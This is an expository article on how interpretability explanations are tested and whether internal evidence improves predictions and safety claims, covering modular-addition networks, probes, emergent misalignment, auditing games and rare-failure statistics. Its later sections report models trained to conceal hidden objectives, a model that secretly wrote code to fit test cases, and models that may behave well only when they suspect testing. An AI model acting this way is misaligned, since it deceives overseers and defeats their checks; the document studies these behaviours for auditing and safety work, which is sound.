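With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. Eight steps at frequency 14 go 112/113 of the way around the circle, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With all five frequencies, that same wrong answer scores 1.4, and the right answer scores 5. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network as doing the same clock-like addition on several circles at once.

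### Predicting results in advance

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that regulators could test developers with a prediction evaluation. The regulator describes new tests to the developer, who must predict whether the model will pass each one without running them. A developer who does little better than chance probably does not know how the model's earlier results carry over to other situations.

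Accurate prediction is weaker evidence of understanding. Anyone who can add could predict all 12,769 of the finished network's answers without knowing that it uses cosines. Hubinger (2023) points out in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* that a developer could also predict what a model will do by training a similar one and observing it. In *measuring predictability of persona evaluations*, Ho asked language models whether they would say various things, such as that it is important to be kind, and predicted each answer from the same model's answers to similar questions. The predictions were good for many models, although making them required no knowledge of how the models worked. They were poor for most of the models once Ho put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of the questions.

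Chan suggests giving the developer only a rough description of the tests, and grading the reasoning behind the predictions as well as their accuracy. Hubinger would rather evaluate whether developers understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it, but admits it is unclear how anyone could prove this. One of his suggestions is to require developers to explain exactly why each past failure happened.

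Another improvement is to measure how much an explanation helps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, define an explanation's usefulness as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Knowing the network's mechanism barely helps a person predict its answers to ordinary sums modulo 113, because people can already add. Questions about a damaged network would be a better test. Suppose someone removed every frequency except 14 and added a little noise. A person who knew the mechanism, and not just arithmetic, could predict that many of the network's mistakes would be off by exactly 8.

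### Describing single units

Researchers can also test a description of one unit. Someone looks at the inputs that activate the unit and writes a description. A second person, or a language model, uses only the description to guess how active the unit will be on other inputs. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true activity. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8.

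The addition network's units are much easier to describe. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activity. But a description can be accurate without showing what the unit contributes. Nanda and colleagues found six frequencies in the network's input weights, but later parts of the network made little use of one of them, so even an accurate description of that frequency would explain little about how the network adds.

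### Removing and swapping parts

To find out what a part contributes, researchers change it and see what happens. They usually start by proposing a circuit, a set of parts that they think produces some behavior. The circuit is faithful if it produces the behavior without the rest of the network, complete if it leaves out no part that contributes, and minimal if it includes no part that it could do without. Barez and colleagues give two related scores:

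necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

In the addition network, the proposed circuit is the five frequencies. Without them, performance falls to chance, one right answer in 113, so necessity is about 0.99. Removing everything else does not hurt performance, so sufficiency is about 1. The output weights extract the sum's position from ten combinations of neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues also tested these smaller pieces, either removing them or keeping only them.

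| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten combinations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten combinations | 5.27 |
| Replace the final scores with the cosine formula | 0.00000005 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7, so the network did worse than chance without the ten combinations.

A circuit that consists of the whole network is always faithful and complete. Hubinger raises this problem for causal scrubbing, a method that scrambles whatever is irrelevant according to an explanation, because someone could pass the test by claiming that the entire model matters for every behavior. Researchers at Redwood, an AI safety organization, have responded by penalizing larger explanations. Removing a part can also understate its importance. If the network has a backup for that part, removing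 it may change nothing even though the network normally relies on it.

Even a faithful, complete and minimal circuit shows only where the computation happens. An interchange intervention tests what the parts represent. Suppose a researcher runs the addition network on 3 + 4, copies the ten values that are supposed to give the position of the sum, and inserts them while the network processes 100 + 50. If the explanation is right, the network should output 7. But copying the entire middle layer would also produce 7, even if the researcher knew nothing about what the layer contains, so the swap is informative only if it is limited to the values the explanation identifies.

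*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) turned requirements like these into axioms and confirmed that the cosine explanation satisfies them. But its results with simplified versions of the internal values indicated that the explanation does not fully capture the network's behavior.

The explanation did let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that didn't show in the network's answers. They tested saved copies from training using only the five frequencies, and found that the network had been building up the circular method since about pass 1,400, while its memorized answers still dominated. Judging only by its answers to unseen pairs, the network seemed to learn addition suddenly, after about 10,000 passes.

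### Rebuilding and editing the mechanism

A person who understands a mechanism should be able to build one. In the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the network's final scores with ones computed from the cosine formula, and the loss fell by about 80%. This shows that the formula adds very well but describes the network slightly less well, because an exact description would have given the same loss as the network. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores, and the rest seems to make the network's predictions slightly worse.

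Rebuilding the whole network proves very little if only the answers have to match. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 113 when the sum is 113 or more would pass, even if its author had never looked inside the network. It is much harder to replace the original parts one at a time and have the rest keep working, as they did when Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons.

Editing the network is a similar test. Suppose an engineer wants every answer to be 1 too high. If the cosine explanation is right, rotating the sum's position by the angle w on each of the five circles before the output weights are applied should be enough. But the engineer could get the same result by shifting the output labels by one or by training the network on altered answers. Success therefore counts as evidence of understanding only if the engineer said in advance which internal change would work and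 why. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking specificity, the share of an edit's total effect that falls on the intended behavior. An edit meant to make a language model more polite would do poorly on this check if it also ruined the model's arithmetic.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a very similar network can add in a different way. They trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, which uses attention to vary how much weight each input gets. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. Both networks placed numbers on circles. The standard one then used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock.

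The other network averaged the two points, which gives the point halfway between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, and the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because the area around each line looks like a pair of opposite slices. It does not require the network to multiply its inputs, which is hard to do with fixed attention. The two methods give these scores at each frequency:

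clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the same for every possible answer c, so the right answer still scores highest. But the factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, so the network cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. It avoids this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

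No test of the finished networks' answers could have revealed the difference. Zhong and colleagues found it partly by checking whether the right answer's score depended on a − b. On their scale, where a low number means strong dependence, the value was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. When they also cut the networks down to three circles, the clock network still got every answer right, while the pizza network got 91.4% right. With one circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts.

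Measuring how well a formula fits the scores is less reliable. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who hadn't considered the pizza formula might have accepted the clock formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ran a similar check on artificial scores and found that each formula explained 81% of the variation in scores produced by the other.

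The wrong method's formula can even fit better. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied another network with fixed attention and found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Yet the network mainly used the pizza method. Its neurons also carried a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which raised the right answer's score when a and b were nearly opposite. The pizza method is weak on those inputs, so the extra signal made the total scores resemble the clock's. When the researchers isolated the part of the computation that implements the pizza method, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

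Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the values it gives at each step also closely match the network's activations at the corresponding layer. The clock explanation of a pizza network gets every answer right, so it is behaviorally faithful to the answers. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because it describes the network as multiplying coordinates when the network averages points. Explanatory faithfulness isn't enough for understanding either, because a complete copy of the weights has it too, so the explanation must also be short.

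### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to test an explanation's accuracy and brevity together, by using it to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every possible input would prove this without any understanding, but that proof would be extremely long. A short proof has to rely on knowledge of how the network works, and must assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

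Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay much more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. The researchers used this explanation to write proofs of different lengths:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
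| Use the network's division into three pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest of these proofs needs about 70 million times fewer calculations than the longest, but it guarantees much less. The explanation leaves out small, noise-like irregularities in the weights. They do little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for them all combining in the most damaging way. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to such proofs.

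Yip and colleagues applied the method to the pizza network, where it exposed a gap in earlier explanations. Researchers knew that the middle layer doubles the angle of the midpoint, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). They knew this only because they had run the layer on every input, and could not say how it did so. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own angle φ and that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Each neuron contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the area:

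∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs over all angles from −π to π, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the clock score for the answer c, apart from the constant. The layer therefore doubles the angle by approximating this integral.

From this, Yip and colleagues proved, without running the layer on all the pairs, that its relative error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The true error is only 3% to 5%. Their explanation does not yet account for the way errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel. It also does not hold for every network. The explanation requires each neuron's input and output weights to have the same main frequency, and this was true of every neuron in only 100 of the 151 networks they trained with the same setup.

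Compact proofs are the hardest of these tests to pass without understanding, but a computer could still do so by searching through millions of possible proofs and finding a short one that no person can follow.

### Can several explanations pass?

Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that tests like these often fail to single out one explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logic problems and searched exhaustively for explanations that met the usual standards. They found different circuits that reproduced the same behavior, different interpretations of a single circuit, and different algorithms that matched the same network's internal states.

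A stricter test can sometimes decide between the candidates. The clock and the pizza both explain a network's correct answers, but they predict different results when only one circle is left. In other cases, both explanations may be true at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from several partial clues. For example, if a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In the networks, each frequency supplies a clue. Whether the clock and the pizza count as one algorithm or two therefore depends on how much detail we want.

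Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend this kind of pluralism. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism of life. Williams and colleagues would judge a description of a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change the network's behavior. This is a good reply when the rival explanations predict the same results from interventions. When their predictions differ, at most one explanation can be right, and researchers still need to do the experiment.

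### The microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated a microprocessor running three old video games, including *Donkey Kong*, and studied it as neuroscientists study brains. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped only one game from working. A transistor is a switch that takes part in basic operations, such as adding two digits, and one game happened to depend on an operation that the others did not need. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specifically for *Donkey Kong*. It is hard to trust these methods on a network that nobody designed if they cannot explain a chip that engineers understand completely.

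The study is strong evidence against relying on removal alone. A part can be necessary for one behavior and no other, and we may still have no idea what it does. The study is weaker evidence against the other tests. An interchange intervention would expose the mistake, because copying the state of one of these transistors into another game would not make *Donkey Kong* appear. The explanation of the addition network also gives a formula for each step, which a list of important parts does not.

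Jonas and Kording tested methods on a system whose workings they already knew, an approach that is also worth copying. Even with a network as simple as the one that adds, researchers can misidentify the mechanism if they look only at how well a formula fits.

### Which parts should an explanation use?

Every test that looks inside a network requires researchers to choose how to divide it into parts. Neurons are the obvious choice, but Williams and colleagues note that a neuron often has no single clear role. Many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researcher sets the length of the list, and a longer list may split one feature into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating such an analysis with different random starting points and reporting which features reappear.

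Some neurons have clear roles. In the addition network, Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons respond mainly to one frequency and affect the final scores almost entirely at that frequency. If larger models were like this, researchers could test descriptions of parts that are already there, and worry less that their own choices had created those parts.

Even then, a complete and accurate list of what every neuron responds to would leave out the algorithm. No single neuron in the addition network computes the position of the sum. For frequency 14, that takes a group of 44 neurons. Similarly, a neuron's rectangle in the pizza network means little until it is added to the others.

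### How much of a frontier model has passed?

Only small parts of the largest models have passed any of these tests, and there is no agreed way to say what fraction of a model those parts make up. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that most research locates particular features or circuits but does not produce an understanding of a whole network.

Researchers have altered some concepts inside large commercial models and found that the output changed as expected. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that estimates which words an internal state will make the model more likely to produce. Researchers can then push the state toward or away from a concept and check whether the output changes accordingly. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier layers are hard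 to interpret, and later ones mostly show the output the model is about to produce. The method also works on one token at a time, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. Its researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model did. Nobody has used an explanation to rebuild a frontier model or to prove a useful limit on its errors. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a single layer that does one kind of sum.

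## Does knowing the mechanism improve prediction in new conditions?

Knowing a network's mechanism has clearly improved predictions of whether it will solve a familiar kind of problem when the problem looks unfamiliar. The evidence is mixed for other kinds of prediction. In several careful comparisons, forecasters who saw only inputs and outputs did at least as well as those who could also look inside the network.

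A useful comparison gives two forecasters the same question and lets only one of them look inside the network. Many studies don't do this. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses activations to predict what a model will do later, but compares its results only with random guesses and the average outcome. In *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026), the baseline also uses activations. Both find that activations carry information about what the model will do, but someone who had read only the transcript might have predicted it equally well.

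### Predicting mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to tell which of a language model's answers were right. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item costs between two given amounts. Earlier research suggested that models solve this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. Huang and colleagues located the internal values that play this role in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and used the internal values in two ways:

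1. Counterfactual simulation copies a value from the new question into the network while it processes other questions that it is known to get right. If the copied value keeps producing the answers that the mechanism implies, the model's answer to the new question is probably right.
2. Value probing trains a simple classifier to read the value, such as "above the limit" or "below the limit". A clear reading suggests a right answer, and an ambiguous one suggests a mistake.

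The behavioral baseline was the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to its own words. Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe to separate right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the question, regardless of the role those activations played. The table shows the AUROC for the best version of each method, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
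|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, usual form | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Price range, lira sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Choosing the right name, usual form | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | over 0.99 |
| Choosing the right name, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| Following an instruction, usual form | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

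The ordinary probe was the best method for price questions in their usual form, but a new currency sign made it nearly useless. The performance of counterfactual simulation fell much less. It did best in eight of the ten changed conditions and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

These predictions are about whether an answer is correct, and they can be made only after the model has produced it. Here, anyone could check the answer by comparing three prices, without looking inside the model, so the method is useful only where the right answer is unknown or hard to check. It also requires extra runs of the network for every question. But it can work with very incomplete knowledge of the mechanism. For MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the researchers knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. When they added distracting text, counterfactual simulation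 scored 0.81 and confidence scored 0.77. Without the distracting text, confidence did slightly better.

Methods that use a model's internals have less to work from on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still solve it after a change to details such as the side lengths of a triangle. In preliminary tests on one model with 8 billion weights, an ordinary probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, so the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Neither method relied on a known mechanism for solving the problems.

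### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests. A linear probe classifies a request by adding up all the activations at some point in the network, each multiplied by a learned weight, while a sparse autoencoder probe uses only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers hoped that a probe using a few meaningful features would be less likely to rely on accidental clues than one using thousands of raw activations.

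They trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request, and the test prompts used different ones from the training prompts. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fit the data and also worked on new prompts similar to the training ones, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

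*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar gap in predicting whether a model needs to use a tool. Probes on raw activations were right 81.0% of the time for one model and 81.8% for another, compared with 71.4% and 75.3% for autoencoder features. One possible reason is that autoencoders miss many of the features present. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

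The features did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, which could have misled either probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also expose such problems. All of this is evidence against one popular way of dividing a network into parts. It isn't evidence that people predict better without looking inside the network, because a linear probe reads activations too.

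### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The misalignment surprised researchers because describing the training data as "insecure code" gives little reason to expect a model that tries to harm people.

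Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find features that had become more active after fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened promising ones to see how the model's behavior changed. The "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the greatest effect. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

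A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Some of those characters would give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate them, including their other bad habits.

Wang and colleagues then mixed good and bad training data in different proportions. When only 5% of the data was bad, the persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the misalignment score on their 44-question behavioral test was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Monitoring the feature would therefore have revealed a problem earlier than the test did.

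It is less clear how early that warning came. The models that misbehaved had been trained on more bad data, so the feature's rise at 5% bad data does not show that the model trained on that mix would ever have misbehaved. A longer behavioral test might also have caught rare malicious answers. And the researchers found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. When they repeated the first step of the search using only the training data, the feature was still among the 100 that had increased most, but they don't know how well the second step would work without questions that bring out the bad behavior.

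### The auditing game and its successors

Also in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of the teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only converse with the model. The result shows that access helps, but not whether the teams succeeded by understanding a mechanism or by searching the training data.

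Trenton Bricken and colleagues then made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach by having an agent investigate 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied openings and had the investigated model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

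Tools that examined or altered activations had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by nearly four points. With an autoencoder, the agent discovered one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 through conversation alone. Choosing the first words of the model's replies, with a second language model suggesting them, worked in 15 of 16 attempts.

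Sometimes the agent had useful internal evidence but failed to use it. For a model that secretly wrote code to fit particular test cases, the autoencoder returned features connected with competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that success without internal access correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model put its planted bias into words. The results of an auditing game therefore depend partly on how researchers planted the behavior.

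### Forecasting the effect of an edit

The most direct comparison so far uses behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses to prompts, many of them from real users, and tested what caused them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

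The forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, then saw the original transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. It did this either without additional tools or with one of three tools that read the target's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder. The other two were language models trained to answer questions about activations or describe them in words.

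None of the tools improved the forecaster's predictions. In repeated tests on Gemma with different settings, they changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The result was the same with forecasters from OpenAI and Google. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but in one analysis they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

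Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviors are easier for such tools because these behaviors show up as topics that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt, where the forecaster can read it. Defenders of the tools say they are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. But when the researchers took four causes that one tool had helped discover, older Claude models given a description of the behavior guessed each cause within three tries at least 60% of the time.

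More behavioral evidence did help. After Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of thousands of edits, the models were better at predicting the effects of new edits, even on transcripts from a different source. A model trained to predict its own behavior did no better than another model trained on the same data, so there was no sign that its predictions relied on private information about its own workings.

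The forecasters could only read activations. The researchers did not let them change the prompt, which would have amounted to running the experiment, or change activations, which would have come close to it. These rules excluded methods like counterfactual simulation, which was the most successful in Huang and colleagues' study.

### Will the mechanism still be there?

Critics of this approach doubt that findings about one model will hold for the next. They say it assumes "fixity of structure", meaning that the internal organization of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to work on more capable ones. A probe that detects planning inside a model could miss a plan that an agent keeps in an external file. Developers may also abandon the transformer. Researchers had to adapt their transformer tools to use them on Mamba, a rival design, even though its calculations are equivalent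 to a form of attention.

On the evidence so far, the answer depends on the mechanism. The detailed explanation of how the pizza network adds fitted only 100 of 151 networks trained in the same way. Persona features seem to generalize better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models, and strengthening a single feature could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona's internal representation before a misaligned version of the model existed. If that works on new models, developers could check for the danger before fine-tuning. Similar behavior is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates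 after narrow training on medicine (26.8%), finance (34.5%) and sports (27.3%), but different mechanisms could produce similar rates.

A second objection is that large networks may be too complex to predict by any shortcut. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that advanced AI will be more like an ecosystem, whose exact behavior can be found only by letting it run. The best way to predict a system's behavior would then be to run it in the environment in question. The essay accepts that simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but only limited ones.

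A commenter replied that limited predictions may be all we need. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next chess move without running the program, but someone who knows roughly how it searches for good positions can predict that it will win. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity makes internal knowledge useless. It is less helpful as an argument for studying a system's internals, because AlphaZero's past results would support the same prediction. To show that internal knowledge improves prediction, we need cases where there is no such record or where the record comes from different conditions.

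### The size of the advantage

The advantage is largest when researchers already know how a network does a task and want to know whether it still does it that way. In this setting, Huang and colleagues gained about 14% on average, and far more in their best cases. But their baselines were fairly weak, since none used a capable language model to check the answers. When Karvonen and colleagues used a much stronger baseline on more varied questions, the advantage disappeared.

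Examining a model's internals has raised the success rate at finding hidden behavior by a few points on some models and lowered it by a few on others, while better prompting has raised it by more than 20 points overall. Persona features may show that training is going wrong earlier than behavioral tests do, but nobody has measured how often such warnings would be right on models whose problems were still unknown.

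Internal evidence would be most valuable in the cases that are hardest to score. Suppose a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, but never says so. Its transcript might look exactly like that of a model that behaves well anyway, and no simple edit to the prompt would distinguish the two. A tool that reads activations might distinguish them, but researchers would have no independent answer to check it against. Karvonen and colleagues regard their tools' failure on checkable questions as a bad sign for these harder ones.

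## Can behavioral tests support safety claims about conditions never tested?

Behavioral tests can support such claims only with the help of an assumption that the tests cannot check: that the model will behave in the new conditions as it did in the old ones. The argument from tests to safety runs roughly as follows:

1. A model got through n tests without a serious failure.
2. So it rarely fails on cases like those in the tests.
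3. The cases it meets in use will be like those in the tests.
4. So it will rarely fail in use.
5. Failures that rare are acceptable, given the harm each could do.

Step 2 follows from elementary statistics, but it establishes less than people tend to expect. Step 5 is a judgment about a particular use. Step 3 is the weakest because people use models in ways no tester thought of, and a model may be able to distinguish tests from real use.

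### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean tests, a statistician can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion independent tests without a failure. Rewording the same request 10,000 times would not produce 10,000 independent tests.

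Engineers who build software for aircraft and railways ran into this problem long ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000. Civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

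Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA that year. Testing whether a flight system's failure probability is as low as one in a billion per ten-hour flight would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. But they also calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. AI developers are somewhere between these two cases. They can run many copies of a model and get through millions of short questions, but a person or a program has to judge every answer, and they cannot repeat a task a billion times if it takes an agent hours.

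Other kinds of evidence provide only limited help. If a company's method has produced n reliable products in a row, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will be reliable at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten reliable products, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will be unreliable. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining a good record with long testing gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

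### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, and studied how the highest probability grows as they add more queries. They found that the highest probability p among n queries roughly follows

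−log p = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the test set. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst in 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase, the worst query in 100,000 will succeed about once in 60 attempts. A developer could see this coming without having observed a single harmful answer in ordinary testing.

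When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. Their largest extrapolation was to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, while a popular model may answer a million times as many as its developer tested. They also assumed that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, and did not study what happens when the sources differ.

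Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare answers to a single query. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times at random, 74% got at least one. Sampling that much is expensive, so the researchers made a less safe variant of each model, sampled from the variant, and corrected for the difference. Each harmful answer x counts as

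(probability that the original gives x) / (probability that the variant gives x)

of a failure. For example, if the variant gives a certain harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original once in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can still mislead if the original fails in ways the variant seldom does, since those failures will rarely turn up in the sample. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one query says little about a slightly different one.

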